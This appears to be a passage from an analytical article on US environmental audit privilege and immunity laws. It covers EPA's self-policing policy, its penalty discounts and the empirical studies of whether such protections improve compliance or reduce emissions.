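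In 1996 EPA began to use this leverage by asking Michigan, Texas and Idaho to change their audit laws before it would hand over certain clean air programmes. Steven Herman, EPA's head of enforcement, told state officials that federal statutes set "a bottom line below which no state can go". According to news reports that Stensvaag collected, Texas received only interim approval for its air permit programme, opponents of Ohio's law asked for the state to lose its enforcement powers, and Michigan's governor called for congressional hearings on EPA's conduct.

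In February 1997, EPA told its regional offices which powers a state would normally have to keep (Herman, Perciasepe and colleagues, *Statement of Principles*). The document conflicts on several points with the model bill that ALEC had approved the year before.

| Issue | What Herman and colleagues expected | What ALEC's model provides |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal cases | No privilege in criminal investigations or prosecutions | The privilege applies, with exceptions such as fraud and failure to correct |
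| Money saved by violating | The state can recover penalties when the benefit is significant | An optional exception to immunity |
| Serious harm | The state can recover penalties | An optional exception to immunity |
| Repeat violations | The state can recover penalties | No separate exception, though a pattern may help to prove intent |
| Whistleblowers | No sanctions for people who report violations | A fine of up to $25,000 for wrongly disclosing an audit report |

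The last row shows a danger in the model. An employee could be guilty of a misdemeanour for giving a newspaper an audit report that showed a plant was poisoning a river.

In their memorandum, Herman and colleagues wrote that a state could satisfy EPA by limiting its immunity to minor violations or by exempting federal programmes from its audit law. Where a statute was ambiguous, an opinion from the state's attorney general might be enough. They stated that they preferred states to use policies and enact no immunity at all.

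EPA's *Audit Privilege and Immunity Laws*, a web page from the early 2000s, reports that the agency had resolved these issues with states. It links to a list, updated in April 2002, that shows which laws states had corrected. The current Texas Act is consistent with at least two of EPA's demands. Its privilege covers civil and administrative cases but not criminal ones, and the state can still order repairs when immunity applies.

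By 2003 the wider trend was for states to limit their privileges and immunities or adopt more flexible penalty policies. California's air regulator adopted such a policy in 2020, offering penalty reductions of up to 75% to companies that disclose illegal software in vehicles. ALEC, however, reapproved its model in 2013 and 2017.

### When the case is in federal court

A state audit law gives a company little protection from EPA, even if EPA accepts the law. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 501, a state audit privilege does not bind a federal court hearing a suit to enforce the Clean Air Act or Clean Water Act.

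The Houston plant may be safe from a Texas fine and still face a federal one, because the Act's immunity covers only state sanctions. EPA could also demand the audit report. Hester has worked on disputes in which the agency invoked its information-request power to seek audits that state law made privileged. A neighbour who brought a citizen suit in federal court could ask for the report too.

A neighbour suing a firm might not need its audit report, because no state audit law protects the reports that firms must file with the government, such as those Friends of the Earth used against Eastman Kodak. An audit report is most useful when it covers something the firm had no duty to measure, or when the neighbour has to prove how long managers knew about a leak.

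A federal judge could still recognise an audit privilege without a statute, and a few have considered it. In 1990 a court in Connecticut refused to do so in the federal government's Clean Water Act suit against a company called Dexter. In 1994 a Florida court protected a company's reviews of past pollution in a dispute over who should pay for a cleanup. A Georgia court also recognised the privilege in 1996. These rulings give a firm some reassurance in a case against another company, but much less in one against the government.

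A firm that wants EPA to reduce a federal penalty has to disclose the violation to EPA, and doing so may reduce its secrecy in state court. ALL4, an environmental consultancy, warns that the Texas privilege does not cover disclosures to federal agencies and that making one may waive the privilege.

Hester proposes that federal courts recognise a limited audit privilege of their own because most states now offer audits some form of protection. The U.S. Supreme Court gave weight to state law when it created the psychotherapist privilege in *Jaffee v. Redmond*, but by then all fifty states had one. Only about twenty states have a privilege for environmental audits, several others have let theirs lapse, and many of the rest offer only lower penalties, which do not require audits to be kept secret.

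## EPA's audit policy, which cuts penalties without granting a privilege

EPA opposes audit privileges, but its audit policy encourages firms to look for violations by reducing penalties. A firm that finds a violation, reports it promptly and fixes it gives up secrecy about the violation, and in return pays a smaller federal fine or, less often, none.

### From a promise to a discount

In its 1986 policy, EPA encouraged firms to audit themselves and promised not to routinely request the reports. According to Hester, EPA reserved the right to ask for audit material and indicated that it would use it in criminal cases. Firms wanted more certainty, and in 1994 EPA conceded that the policy had a "PR problem". By then, Oregon and other states had begun to pass privilege laws.

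EPA introduced the discount on fines in December 1995, in *Incentives for Self-Policing* (1995). A revised version, EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), kept the same structure and remains the main policy today. Among other changes, it gave firms 21 days instead of ten to disclose a violation, according to ISHN's *EPA revises self-disclosure policies*.

### The nine conditions

To get full relief under the 2000 policy, a firm must meet nine conditions:

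1. **Systematic discovery.** The firm found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system, meaning documented procedures for preventing, detecting and correcting violations.
2. **Voluntary discovery.** It did not find the violation through monitoring, sampling or auditing that a law, permit, order or settlement required.
3. **Prompt disclosure.** It told EPA in writing within 21 days of discovering that a violation had occurred or might have occurred. If another law sets a shorter deadline, that one applies.
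4. **Independent discovery.** It disclosed the violation before a government inspection, investigation or information request began, before an outsider complained or gave notice of a lawsuit, and before an employee blew the whistle. It also acted before a regulator was about to find the violation.
5. **Correction.** It fixes the violation within 60 days of discovery, certifies this in writing and remedies any harm. If it needs longer, it must tell EPA before the 60 days end.
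6. **Prevention.** It agrees in writing to take steps against a recurrence.
7. **No repeats.** The same or a closely related violation has not occurred at the facility in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across the firm's facilities in the past five.
8. **No excluded violations.** The violation did not cause serious actual harm, could not have posed an imminent and substantial danger, and did not break the terms of an order or settlement.
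9. **Cooperation.** The firm gives EPA the information it needs to decide whether the policy applies.

A firm that fails only the first condition gets 75% off the gravity-based penalty, the part that reflects how serious the violation was. EPA also will not recommend prosecuting a firm that meets the other eight conditions, unless its management concealed or condoned violations or senior managers knowingly took part. This assurance does not cover individual employees, and the Justice Department ultimately decides whether to bring charges.

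Unlike Texas, EPA does not require notice before an audit or set a date for finishing one. But the 21-day disclosure period can start during the audit. EPA (2021) explains in its answers to frequently asked questions that the period begins when any employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a specific violation may have occurred. If an auditor at the Houston chemical plant measures too much vapour on the first day of a three-month audit, the plant must disclose the leak long before the audit ends. The plant only has to report that a violation may have occurred, without admitting one.

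The second condition rules out many violations of air and water law, because those laws require firms to monitor themselves. Violations that a plant finds while preparing the yearly compliance certification for a major federal air permit generally do not qualify. The Houston plant therefore needs to find its leak in a voluntary audit. If it does, a separate legal duty to report the leak would not disqualify it, because the condition concerns only how the plant found the violation.

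Hester argues that the phrase "serious actual harm" in the eighth condition is vague, and so may discourage audits at the firms with the most serious reasons to do them. EPA replies that it has rarely refused relief on this ground. It applied the exclusion fewer than a dozen times between 1995 and 2020, a period in which nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations. One of those cases involved the evacuation of a surrounding community, and another involved an employee's death.

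EPA evidently reads the exclusion narrowly. The figure is weaker evidence that the exclusion does not deter firms from disclosing, because those that feared it may never have come forward. In addition, most of the disclosed violations were failures to file reports, which seldom cause serious harm directly.

### When disclosure costs less than silence

An EPA penalty has two parts. The economic benefit is the money the firm saved by violating the law, and the gravity-based penalty is the punishment added on top. EPA can collect the economic benefit even from a firm that meets all nine conditions, so that a firm that delayed spending on pollution control doesn't keep an advantage over competitors that paid on time. EPA may waive the economic benefit if the amount is insignificant.

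Suppose the Houston plant saved $60,000 by running its tanks with worn seals, and the gravity-based penalty would be $240,000. If EPA finds the leak first, the plant pays the full $300,000. If the plant discloses the leak and meets all nine conditions, it pays $60,000. If it found the leak by chance, it gets only 75% relief and pays the $60,000 plus a quarter of the gravity-based penalty, for a total of $120,000.

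Let *p* be the chance that EPA would find the leak without the plant's help. A plant that stays silent can expect to pay *p* × $300,000 on average, so disclosure is cheaper when:

- *p* is above $60,000 ÷ $300,000, or 20%, with full relief
- *p* is above $120,000 ÷ $300,000, or 40%, with 75% relief

This calculation leaves out the cost of correcting the violation and any private lawsuits. Suppose new seals cost $100,000 and the plant would install them only if it disclosed the leak or got caught. With full relief, disclosure now costs $160,000 and detection costs $400,000, so the threshold rises to 40%. If publicity would also bring $100,000 in claims from neighbours in either case, the threshold rises to 52%.

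| Outcome | Penalty | Threshold, penalty only | With repairs | With repairs and lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, full relief | $60,000 | 20% | 40% | 52% |
| Disclosure, 75% relief | $120,000 | 40% | 55% | 64% |
| Detection without disclosure | $300,000 | – | – | – |

A plant that intends to replace the seals whether or not it discloses the leak can ignore the repair cost. Neighbours may also discover the leak without EPA's help, which makes silence less attractive than it appears in the last column.

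### Reporting a violation and looking for one

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed theoretically that an agency can offer such discounts to people who report themselves without weakening deterrence, if the reduced penalty equals what a violator who stays silent can expect to pay on average. With a 20% chance of detection, the Houston plant faces an average cost of $60,000 whether it reports or not, so the discount doesn't make neglecting its seals more attractive. The agency saves the effort of catching violators who report, and those violators no longer risk the full $300,000.

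EPA's discount does not vary with the chance of detection. Suppose a plant would owe $300,000 if caught but can settle for $60,000 by reporting its own violation. If the chance of detection is 50%, silence costs the plant $150,000 on average, so the offer makes the violation cheaper than it was before. If the chance is 10%, silence costs only $30,000 on average, so the plant has no financial reason to report. EPA limits the first problem by recovering what the firm saved through the violation and denying relief for repeat violations, so a firm has little to gain from planning to violate the law and then confess.

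In Kaplow and Shavell's model, violators know what they have done, but a firm may have to pay for an audit to find out. A regulator therefore has to give the firm a reason to look for violations as well as to fix them, a problem that Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico examined in *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000).

A penalty discount may be large enough to persuade a firm to report a violation it knows about, but too small to persuade it to look for one. Suppose the plant's managers see a one-in-four chance that the tanks leak and a 30% chance that EPA would find a leak. Once they know of a leak, staying silent costs $90,000 on average and disclosing costs $60,000, so disclosure saves $30,000. Before the audit, they have only a one-in-four chance of needing to make that choice, so the expected saving is $7,500. If the audit costs more than that, the discount alone does not justify it,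 even before the managers count repairs and lawsuits.

Pfaff and Sanchirico propose making the fine depend on how hard the firm investigated itself. Because regulators often cannot observe this, Pfaff and Sanchirico considered three substitutes: how the regulator detected the violation, whether the firm disclosed it, and what the firm did to correct it. EPA's policy takes account of disclosure and correction, and its first condition also rewards systematic investigation directly. In the example, finding the leak through an audit saves the plant $60,000. That saving may also determine whether the plant reports the leak. With a 30% chance of detection, a plant that found the leak by accident would pay $120,000 if it reported the leak and an average of $90,000 if it did not.

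### What EPA promises about audit reports

The 2000 policy restates EPA's 1986 promise in firmer words. EPA will "neither request nor use" an audit report to initiate a civil or criminal investigation. However, if it has independent reason to believe a violation occurred, it may seek any relevant information. It may also ask for a report to check whether a firm qualifies for relief, if it cannot get the information elsewhere. A firm that discloses a possible crime must hand over the part of the audit that revealed it.

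The policy defines an audit report as the analysis, conclusions and recommendations, excluding the data collected in the audit and any testimony about the audit. EPA's promise therefore never covers the Houston plant's vapour measurements, although the Texas privilege can.

The audit policy does not legally bind EPA, which describes it as guidance that creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government. EPA may depart from the policy in a particular case and revise it without public notice. The policy applies only to settlements, so a firm that goes to trial cannot rely on it. Some companies asked for a regulation instead, but EPA replied that a policy is easier to amend. The FAA's ban on using pilots' reports, by contrast, is a regulation.

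Hester, who favours stronger protection, says EPA has generally kept its promise. Still, firms had some reason for distrust. In the Price Waterhouse survey of 1995, 12% of respondents said regulators had used audit results against them after they volunteered the information. But the survey covered state as well as federal regulators and came before EPA introduced the penalty discount.

The promise binds only EPA. A state can bring its own case over a violation disclosed to EPA, though some states have agreed that each side will generally defer to the other's settlements. EPA publishes its settlements, and since 2015 it has also favoured releasing unresolved disclosures. It expects a firm that has fully corrected its past violations to face little risk of a citizen suit to enforce pollution law, but a neighbour who claims the vapour made them ill could still sue for damages and use the disclosure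 to help prove the leak.

### Better terms for new owners

A company that buys a plant may inherit violations it did not cause. EPA (2008) offered new owners better terms to encourage them to audit their plants. To qualify, the buyer must not have been responsible for the plant's compliance before the sale, and the violation must have begun under the previous owner. The two companies also cannot have shared a corporate parent, and neither can have been the other's largest owner.

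Within nine months of the sale, the buyer must either disclose its violations promptly or sign an audit agreement with EPA. The agreement sets the scope of the audit and a timetable for disclosure. If EPA inspects the plant during the audit, the buyer can still get relief for violations the agreement covers.

EPA does not charge the buyer for money saved before the sale. If the buyer corrects the violation promptly, EPA also generally waives the charge for the benefit of delayed capital spending, but it still charges for operating costs avoided since the sale. If the Houston plant's $60,000 in savings all went to the seller, a buyer with full relief might owe nothing. Disclosure would then be worthwhile on penalties alone, even if the chance of detection were small.

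New owners can also get relief for some violations that the ordinary policy excludes. These include violations that caused serious harm, if they began before the sale and did not involve a death, an evacuation or another catastrophe. EPA may still pursue the seller over violations the buyer discloses.

### The eDisclosure portal

By 2015 firms were disclosing more violations than EPA could promptly resolve. That December, EPA opened a website to process most civil disclosures automatically. EPA's *Notice of eDisclosure Portal Launch* (2015) left the nine conditions unchanged but divided disclosures into two categories.

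Category 1 covers violations of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA), which requires firms to report on the hazardous chemicals they hold and release. The firm must meet every condition of the policy. The category excludes failures to report a chemical release and violations that brought a significant economic benefit. For violations that qualify, the system issues a notice that the violation is resolved without a penalty, as long as the disclosure was accurate and complete. EPA spot-checks these cases.

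Category 2 covers the other civil disclosures made through the portal, including the Houston plant's leak. The firm receives only an acknowledgement. EPA screens the disclosure for serious concerns such as crimes and imminent hazards, but decides whether the firm qualifies for relief only if it later considers enforcement.

Hester describes these firms as left in limbo. The uncertainty can matter as much as the size of the discount. If the plant's managers see a one-in-four chance that EPA will eventually refuse relief and demand $300,000, the plant's expected payment rises from $60,000 to $120,000, the same as with 75% relief. But EPA may never open a case, and then the plant pays nothing. EPA also says the acknowledgement can serve as evidence of good faith.

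Automation has also made the deadlines more rigid, because the portal cannot extend the 21-day limit and automatically marks late disclosures as ineligible. A firm in Category 2 can take an extra 30 days to correct a violation without giving a reason. If it gives a reason, it can request up to 180 days from discovery, but EPA may later decide that the correction took too long. A separate policy for businesses with 100 or fewer employees normally allows 90 days for correction, and under it EPA can waive the whole gravity-based penalty even without a systematic audit.

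### How many firms use it

About 670 organisations had disclosed violations at more than 2,700 facilities by October 1999. By 2020 the total had passed 10,000 organisations (EPA, 2021). Use of the policy grew from 532 organisations with 1,561 facilities in 2018 to 635 with 1,901 in 2019, according to JD Supra.

These totals do not measure how much pollution the policy prevented. More than half of the disclosures concerned EPCRA reporting. Firefighters and neighbours need these reports to know which chemicals a plant holds, but a late report is easier to disclose and cheaper to correct than a leaking tank. Hester writes that EPA automated the process partly because it was receiving many disclosures of minor violations and few of substantial ones.

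EPA's portal received between 499 and 622 submissions in each fiscal year from 2016 to 2020. In fiscal 2020, Texas alone recorded at least three times as many disclosures under its audit law. The counts are not directly comparable because one federal submission can cover many facilities, but they provide no evidence that firms prefer EPA's policy to a state law that combines immunity with a privilege.

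### "Compliance First"

EPA still presents the 2000 policy on its website with the same nine conditions, but the agency's approach to enforcement has changed. On December 5, 2025, Craig Pritzlaff, then its acting head of enforcement, issued an internal memorandum on a "Compliance First" approach. Fish and Walkley (2026), in *Client Notice EPA Memorandum*, summarise its main goal as compliance rather than prolonged negotiation or aggressive enforcement.

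Law firms saw the new approach as good news for companies that disclose violations. ArentFox Schiff's *How EPA's Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses* reports that the approach emphasises the audit policy's continued importance. Crowell & Moring links the approach to the Justice Department's efforts to encourage companies to report their own crimes. Kelley Drye's earlier *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation under the Trump Administration* predicted that EPA would make the policy simpler to use but warned that firm deadlines and some legal risk remained.

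The memorandum did not give firms an audit privilege or change EPA's penalty policies, and an analysis published by Mondaq calls its language vague. The same analysis suggests that the memorandum might help companies block citizen suits by arguing that the government is already dealing with the violation. If so, disclosing violations would be less risky for them.

Weaker enforcement could discourage disclosure, because the discount is worth less to a firm that is less likely to get caught. *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows* (Aldhous, 2026) describes the agency as retreating from its role in guarding clean air and water. If that retreat cut the Houston plant's chance of detection from 30% to 10%, the average cost of silence would fall from $90,000 to $30,000, which is less than the $60,000 the plant would pay if it disclosed and received full relief.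 EPA would have to cut that payment by more than half to make disclosure worthwhile, and the plant would then keep part of what it saved by breaking the law.

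## What studies of environmental audit protection found

Since the mid-1990s, researchers have tested whether audit privileges, immunity and penalty discounts work, but they have measured four different outcomes: how many firms audit, how many disclose violations, how well firms comply and how much they pollute. Any of these can change without the others. If the Houston plant audits its tanks under the Texas privilege and replaces the seals without telling anyone, it reduces pollution but adds no disclosure. It could also add a disclosure without reducing pollution, by telling EPA that it filed a chemical inventory late.

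### Did protection lead to more audits?

The Price Waterhouse survey of 1995 covered 369 American companies. Besides the 12% who said regulators had used findings they volunteered, 9% said their audit findings had been disclosed involuntarily, according to Hester. Thirty-one companies said volunteered findings had led to enforcement more than once. These answers show that the risk was real for some firms, but not how many stopped auditing because of it, since a company has to audit before anyone can use an audit against it.

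EPA officials thought the fear was exaggerated, and the evidence on EPA's conduct partly supports them. Hester knew of one case in which EPA had demanded audits that were privileged under state law. When Hester asked the agency for others under the Freedom of Information Act, EPA replied that it could identify none. But a Colorado official told a Senate subcommittee in 1997 that EPA had brought cases against several companies that had used the state's audit law.

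A larger survey compared states with and without protection. In 1998 the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which provides educational services to state lawmakers, reported on interviews with environmental managers at 988 manufacturing plants. All the plants held major pollution permits and reported their toxic releases to EPA. In the states with protection, the law or policy had been in place for at least two years.

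| | States with an audit law | States with only a policy | States with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants auditing when surveyed | 78% | 82% | 80% |
| Plants auditing four years earlier | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Auditing plants that had ever disclosed a violation found in an audit | 28% | 29% | 29% |

Auditing grew slightly everywhere and least in the states with audit laws, but none of the differences between the groups of states was statistically significant. Among managers who knew their state had such a law, 62% said it had made no difference to their audit programme and 27% said it had made a minor difference.

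Stoner and Miller, two officials in EPA's enforcement office, published the analysis of these results in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws* (1999). They concluded that the supposed benefits of the laws "simply do not exist". EPA had opposed audit privileges for a decade and paid for the survey, but NCSL and a consultancy wrote the questions, and the consultancy's staff did the interviews.

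That goes further than the figures allow. If the plants were split evenly among the three groups, chance alone could produce a gap of about six percentage points, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. Only 41% of the plants approached took part, and plants with something to hide may have been the most likely to refuse. The survey also covered large, heavily regulated plants, about four-fifths of which were already auditing, so it would not have shown whether a law persuaded small firms to start. It did not measure how thorough the audits were, and a privilege might encourage a plant to look harder or write more candidly without changing whether it audits.

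Still, supporters of the laws had predicted that firms would audit more, and the result does not support that prediction. Plants that did not audit were also more likely to cite fear of disclosure in states with audit laws. There, 47% cited the fear that a regulator would obtain the report and use it in an enforcement action or lawsuit, compared with 36% in states with only a policy. Firms that were already afraid may have lobbied for the laws. Or firms may have remained worried after the laws passed, with good reason, since a state privilege does not bind EPA in federal court.

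Both surveys suggest a stronger motive for auditing, which is to find and correct problems before an inspector does. In the Price Waterhouse survey, 96% of companies said this was one of their reasons for auditing. In the NCSL survey, 90% of auditing plants called it a very important reason. Managers may answer such questions in ways that make them look good, but this answer doesn't flatter them much, since they were admitting that they audited partly because they might be inspected.

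### What firms disclosed

The NCSL figures on disclosure are a weak test of the laws because they count any plant that had *ever* disclosed a violation. A plant in Texas that last disclosed one in 1990, five years before the Texas law, would count the same as one that disclosed because of the law. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) cites later research by the economist Sarah Stafford, who found that policies rewarding disclosure generally made it more likely.

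EPA's pilot programmes suggest that the threat of inspection encourages companies to disclose violations. In 1996 one of its regional offices wrote to 22 small steel mills in the Midwest, offering penalty relief to those that audited themselves and announcing that inspections would follow in 1997. Twelve disclosed violations. In Missouri, another office gave rock-crushing companies three months to admit that they had skipped required emissions tests. Forty-five companies came forward about 70 plants and paid an average of roughly $20,000. EPA pursued companies that did not come forward, and settled the last of those cases for about $400,000.

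Stoner and Miller present these programmes as evidence for enforcement, but each combined a threat with a discount and practical help. EPA also had no comparison group of mills that received the discount without the threat. The results show that a regulator can get many disclosures quickly from a small industry by concentrating on it, but not which part of the package worked.

There is better evidence on how serious the disclosed violations were. Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared violations disclosed under EPA's audit policy between 1994 and 1999 with those EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations and 17% of those EPA found. Failure to notify local authorities about hazardous chemicals on site accounted for 58% of the disclosed violations but almost never appeared in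 ordinary cases.

Because a missing report can be more serious than a small leak, the researchers also compared fines, using the amount EPA proposed before applying the discount. The average was $5,674 for a disclosed violation, $17,800 in cases EPA decided internally and $527,236 in cases it took to court. Disclosed violations usually drew lower fines even within a single statute. Under the Clean Water Act, for instance, the average was $1,320 for disclosed violations and $12,912 in EPA's internal cases.

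The fines are a rough measure of severity. For one kind of hazardous-waste violation, the average proposed fine was $14,256 in internal cases and zero in disclosed ones, which suggests that EPA staff did not always calculate a penalty they meant to waive. The files were also incomplete. Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, found that one regional office listed 31 disclosure cases on its website, but only seven of them were in the national file. Neither problem is likely to explain the gap between 91.5% and 17%.

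The design of the discount may explain this. EPA waives only the gravity-based part of the penalty, so a violator who qualifies for full relief can expect to pay less by disclosing a violation than by staying silent when that part's share of the total penalty is greater than the chance that the violation would go undetected. This is true whatever the size of the total penalty.

The telephone company GTE, for example, disclosed 600 violations at 314 sites, most of them failures to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. GTE had saved only $52,264 by not filing the paperwork, while the gravity-based penalty came to $2.38 million, or 98% of the total. Disclosure was worthwhile if EPA had more than about a 2% chance of discovering the violations itself. The threshold was 20% for the Houston plant, and would be higher still for a plant that had put off buying expensive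 equipment.

Pfaff and colleagues could not confirm this explanation because EPA's files rarely separated the two parts of the penalty. They also considered several others. Firms already have to monitor many emissions by law, so a voluntary audit may find little more, though ordinary enforcement still turned up plenty of emissions violations. Some firms may also have confessed to trivial violations to keep inspectors busy, in which case the policy could do harm by drawing EPA's staff away from serious pollution.

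The study describes what firms told EPA, which may differ from what their audits found. If a plant discovers a leak, repairs it and doesn't report it, the leak won't appear in the files. Firms mostly disclosed paperwork violations, which is good evidence that the discount rarely brings serious violations to EPA's attention but is no evidence that audits rarely find them.

### Compliance with hazardous-waste law

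Stafford's 2005 study is the main attempt to measure how EPA's policy and the state laws affected compliance. It covers the years 1992 to 2001 and about 9,500 facilities that produced or handled large amounts of hazardous waste. Because nobody had records of which facilities had done audits, Stafford used the violations that inspectors found.

This creates a difficulty, because a facility that nobody inspects has no recorded violations, and inspectors tend to visit the places they suspect. Stafford therefore jointly estimated the chance that a facility would be inspected in a given year and the chance that it would be in violation. The table shows the results for a typical facility as each kind of protection is added to the ones above it. A "disclosure policy" here means a state offer of lower penalties for disclosed violations, generally with no audit required.

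| Protection in force | Chance of inspection | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 21% |
| EPA's policy | 31% | 18% |
| EPA's policy and a state privilege | 28% | 15% |
| EPA's policy, privilege and immunity | 32% | 16% |
| All of these and a state disclosure policy | 22% | 12% |

Every protection except immunity appeared to improve compliance, but the evidence is weakest for the federal policy. EPA's policy took effect nationwide at once, so there were no states without it to use for comparison, and anything else that changed in the mid-1990s could have caused the fall in violations. The policy's direct effect was statistically significant in only two of EPA's ten regions, and in one of those regions violations became more likely.

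The small increase under immunity is also doubtful. Stafford marks it as significant, but the estimate is only about one and a half times its standard error, and researchers usually want a ratio of about two.

The estimate for privilege is firmer. Stafford suggests that privilege led firms to audit and to correct problems before they became violations. But state privileges also stop inspectors from reading audit reports, so inspectors may have missed more violations. Either effect would reduce recorded violations, and the study has no audit data to distinguish between them.

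Guerrero and Innes also object that Stafford's measure treats all violations alike, so a facility with one mislabelled drum counts the same as one with a dozen serious breaches. If a law reduced the number of facilities with violations, the measure would therefore show an improvement even if the worst facilities got worse.

Stafford cautiously concludes that there is little basis for arguing that these policies made compliance worse. This weakens the critics' prediction that leniency would encourage violations, but it does not show that privileges made firms obey the law.

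### Do firms that audit comply better?

Even if a privilege leads to more audits, the public gains only if audits do some good. Two studies published in 2011 disagreed about whether they do. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2012) summarise both studies, one of which was their own, in *Firm Decision-making Structure and Compliance with Environmental Regulations*.

Khanna and Widyawati studied plants owned by S&P 500 companies. Plants whose parent company said it had an audit programme were at the time complying better with the Clean Air Act. The earlier study by Evans, Liu and Stafford found that audits had no significant effect on long-run compliance among hazardous waste producers in Michigan.

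Michigan suited the research because its law, like the Texas one, requires a firm that wants immunity to notify the state before it audits. From these notices, the researchers learned which plants had planned an audit, information that Stafford had lacked for the country as a whole. The notices don't cover every audit, since a plant can audit without giving notice and forgo immunity.

The notices also showed that larger plants were more likely to audit and that plants with poor compliance records were less likely to. Because the plants that audited already tended to have better compliance records, a simple comparison with other plants would overstate the effect of audits. Both 2011 studies used statistical methods meant to correct for this.

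The two results can both be right, because one study concerned air pollution in the short run and the other hazardous waste in the long run. The studies also measured audits at different levels. Khanna and Widyawati relied on statements from parent companies, which describe the plants accurately only if the plants follow company policy. Evans and colleagues checked this with 171 Michigan firms that owned 730 plants. In about 90% of the firms, either every plant gave notice of an audit or none did. But when the researchers added controls for how uniform a firm's plants were likely to be, the estimated effect of audits on clean air compliance changed. In the published version, *Standardization and the Impacts of Voluntary Program Participation* (2015), Evans, Liu and Stafford urge caution about studies that assume a firm treats all its plants alike.

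An audit may harm compliance as well as help it. Earnhart and Harrington (2014), in *Effect of audits on the extent of compliance with wastewater discharge limits*, point out that audits may improve a plant's treatment equipment and methods but may also distract its staff with paperwork. If the two effects are equally strong, compliance stays the same.

Research on facilities that took up EPA's offer of lower penalties is more encouraging. Firms that disclosed violations complied better afterwards, and facilities that promised to police themselves had fewer abnormal toxic releases on average. But regulators also reduced their scrutiny of those facilities, and a plant with fewer inspections will have fewer recorded violations even if it changes nothing. The drop in releases is better evidence, but it doesn't show how many of these firms had decided to improve before they approached EPA.

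### Privilege, immunity and toxic emissions

Guerrero and Innes added up the toxic air emissions that plants reported to EPA from 1989 to 2003 for each of 93 industries in each of the fifty states. They compared each industry's emissions within a state before and after the law changed, adjusting for national trends. They analyzed Clean Air Act inspections the same way.

| State rule | Reported toxic emissions | Inspections |
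|---|---|---|
| Privilege | 8.1% to 15.7% lower | 5% to 15% lower |
| Complete immunity for disclosed violations | 4.5% to 11.7% higher | 7% to 17% higher |
| Lower penalties for disclosed violations | 8.7% to 11% lower where only small businesses qualified | 5% to 10% lower |

Guerrero and Innes explain the pattern as a balance between two effects. Protection encourages firms to audit, which helps them find and stop pollution, but it also makes violations cheaper, which weakens the incentive to prevent them. They think the first effect is stronger under privilege and the second is stronger under complete immunity, since an immune firm pays only to fix the problem. States then inspect more to make up for the lost deterrence.

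If this is correct, legislatures should keep the privilege and drop the immunity. *Self-Policing Statutes* (Guerrero and Innes, 2013), the published version of the paper, repeats the findings on privilege and on sweeping immunity.

Few states had a privilege without immunity, though, as 20 of the 26 states with either one had both. Adding the two estimates gives a fall in emissions of about 4% for states with both. That is the relevant figure for lawmakers who cite the study in favour of a typical audit law, but it is so small that a modest error in either estimate could account for all of it.

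The proposed mechanism is also hard to reconcile with the NCSL survey. If privilege cut emissions by prompting more audits, plants in states with audit laws should have been auditing more than plants elsewhere, but in 1998 they were not. Firms may have improved their audits rather than done more of them, or may have increased their auditing only after 1998. Guerrero and Innes had no data on audits, so they could not check.

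The emissions figures are also imperfect because plants report their own emissions. An audit that finds an unnoticed leak could raise a plant's reported emissions in the same year that its actual emissions begin to fall. Much of what plants report is also legal, and a state's total can fall because a factory switched chemicals or lost business to a competitor elsewhere. The study adjusts for industry size and several other such influences.

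### Why the effects are hard to isolate

A state may adopt an audit law because regulators are putting pressure on its industries, or because a new majority wants lighter enforcement generally. Comparing each state with itself over time controls for differences that never change, such as geography, but not for a political change that happens in the same year as the law.

Guerrero and Innes reply that no single industry was large enough to drive its state's decision, since the average industry produced less than 0.2% of the state's emissions. But the industries in the study together accounted for nearly all reported emissions before 1998, and industries lobby together. A trade association that wins an audit law may also win other concessions in the same legislative session.

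One way to avoid the problem of differences between willing and unwilling participants is to study an audit that firms cannot refuse. Gray, Shadbegian and Wolverton (2026), in *Evidence of How Electronic Reporting and Automated Auditing Affects Regulatory Compliance*, examine the first American programme to require online reports of wastewater discharges and audit them automatically. Research of this kind can show how better information affects compliance, but not whether a privilege would persuade a firm to collect the information voluntarily.

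Undetected violations are a harder problem. Stafford's method for dealing with them requires at least one factor that affects inspections but not whether a facility complies. Stafford used the number of violations found across the state in the previous year, reasoning that facilities would not generally know it. This is plausible, but the assumption would fail if a bad year for the state's economy led many firms to neglect compliance for two years in a row.

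Attempts to separate the effect of privilege from that of immunity depend on a handful of states. Guerrero and Innes count four states with a privilege alone and two, New Jersey and Rhode Island, with immunity alone. Stafford lists five with a privilege alone and only Rhode Island with immunity alone. A few other states passed the two protections at different times, which makes the effects slightly easier to separate. With so few cases, reclassifying one state could change the result, and so could an unrelated event such as the closure of a large smelter in Arkansas.

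Both studies found that privilege does better than immunity, although they used different data and measured different things. Their agreement is some evidence for this finding, but weaker because both relied on the same few states over much the same years.

### Hester's proposal for an experiment

Given this uncertainty, Hester proposes that regulators test different kinds of protection, measure their effects, and use the results to set the terms of a privilege. Courts and legislatures have usually set the terms first and argued about the effects afterwards.

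Some of the research would need no new powers. Researchers could compare how often the same company discloses violations to EPA and to its state, to see whose offer it prefers. They could also repeat the surveys of the 1990s, which Hester says nobody has updated, now that firms have decades of experience with the laws. In a simulation, volunteers could play plant managers deciding whether to disclose a violation, without knowing what the researchers were testing. The volunteers would not be risking their jobs, and Hester acknowledges that hypothetical choices may reveal little about real ones.

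A field experiment would be the most informative step, though Hester does not give a detailed design for one. EPA could, for example, randomly assign companies to two groups and make a binding promise to one group never to request its audit reports. It should assign whole companies rather than individual plants, because the Michigan evidence suggests that plants under one owner tend to act alike. It would then inspect a random sample from both groups equally often, so that differences in inspection could not explain a difference in violations.

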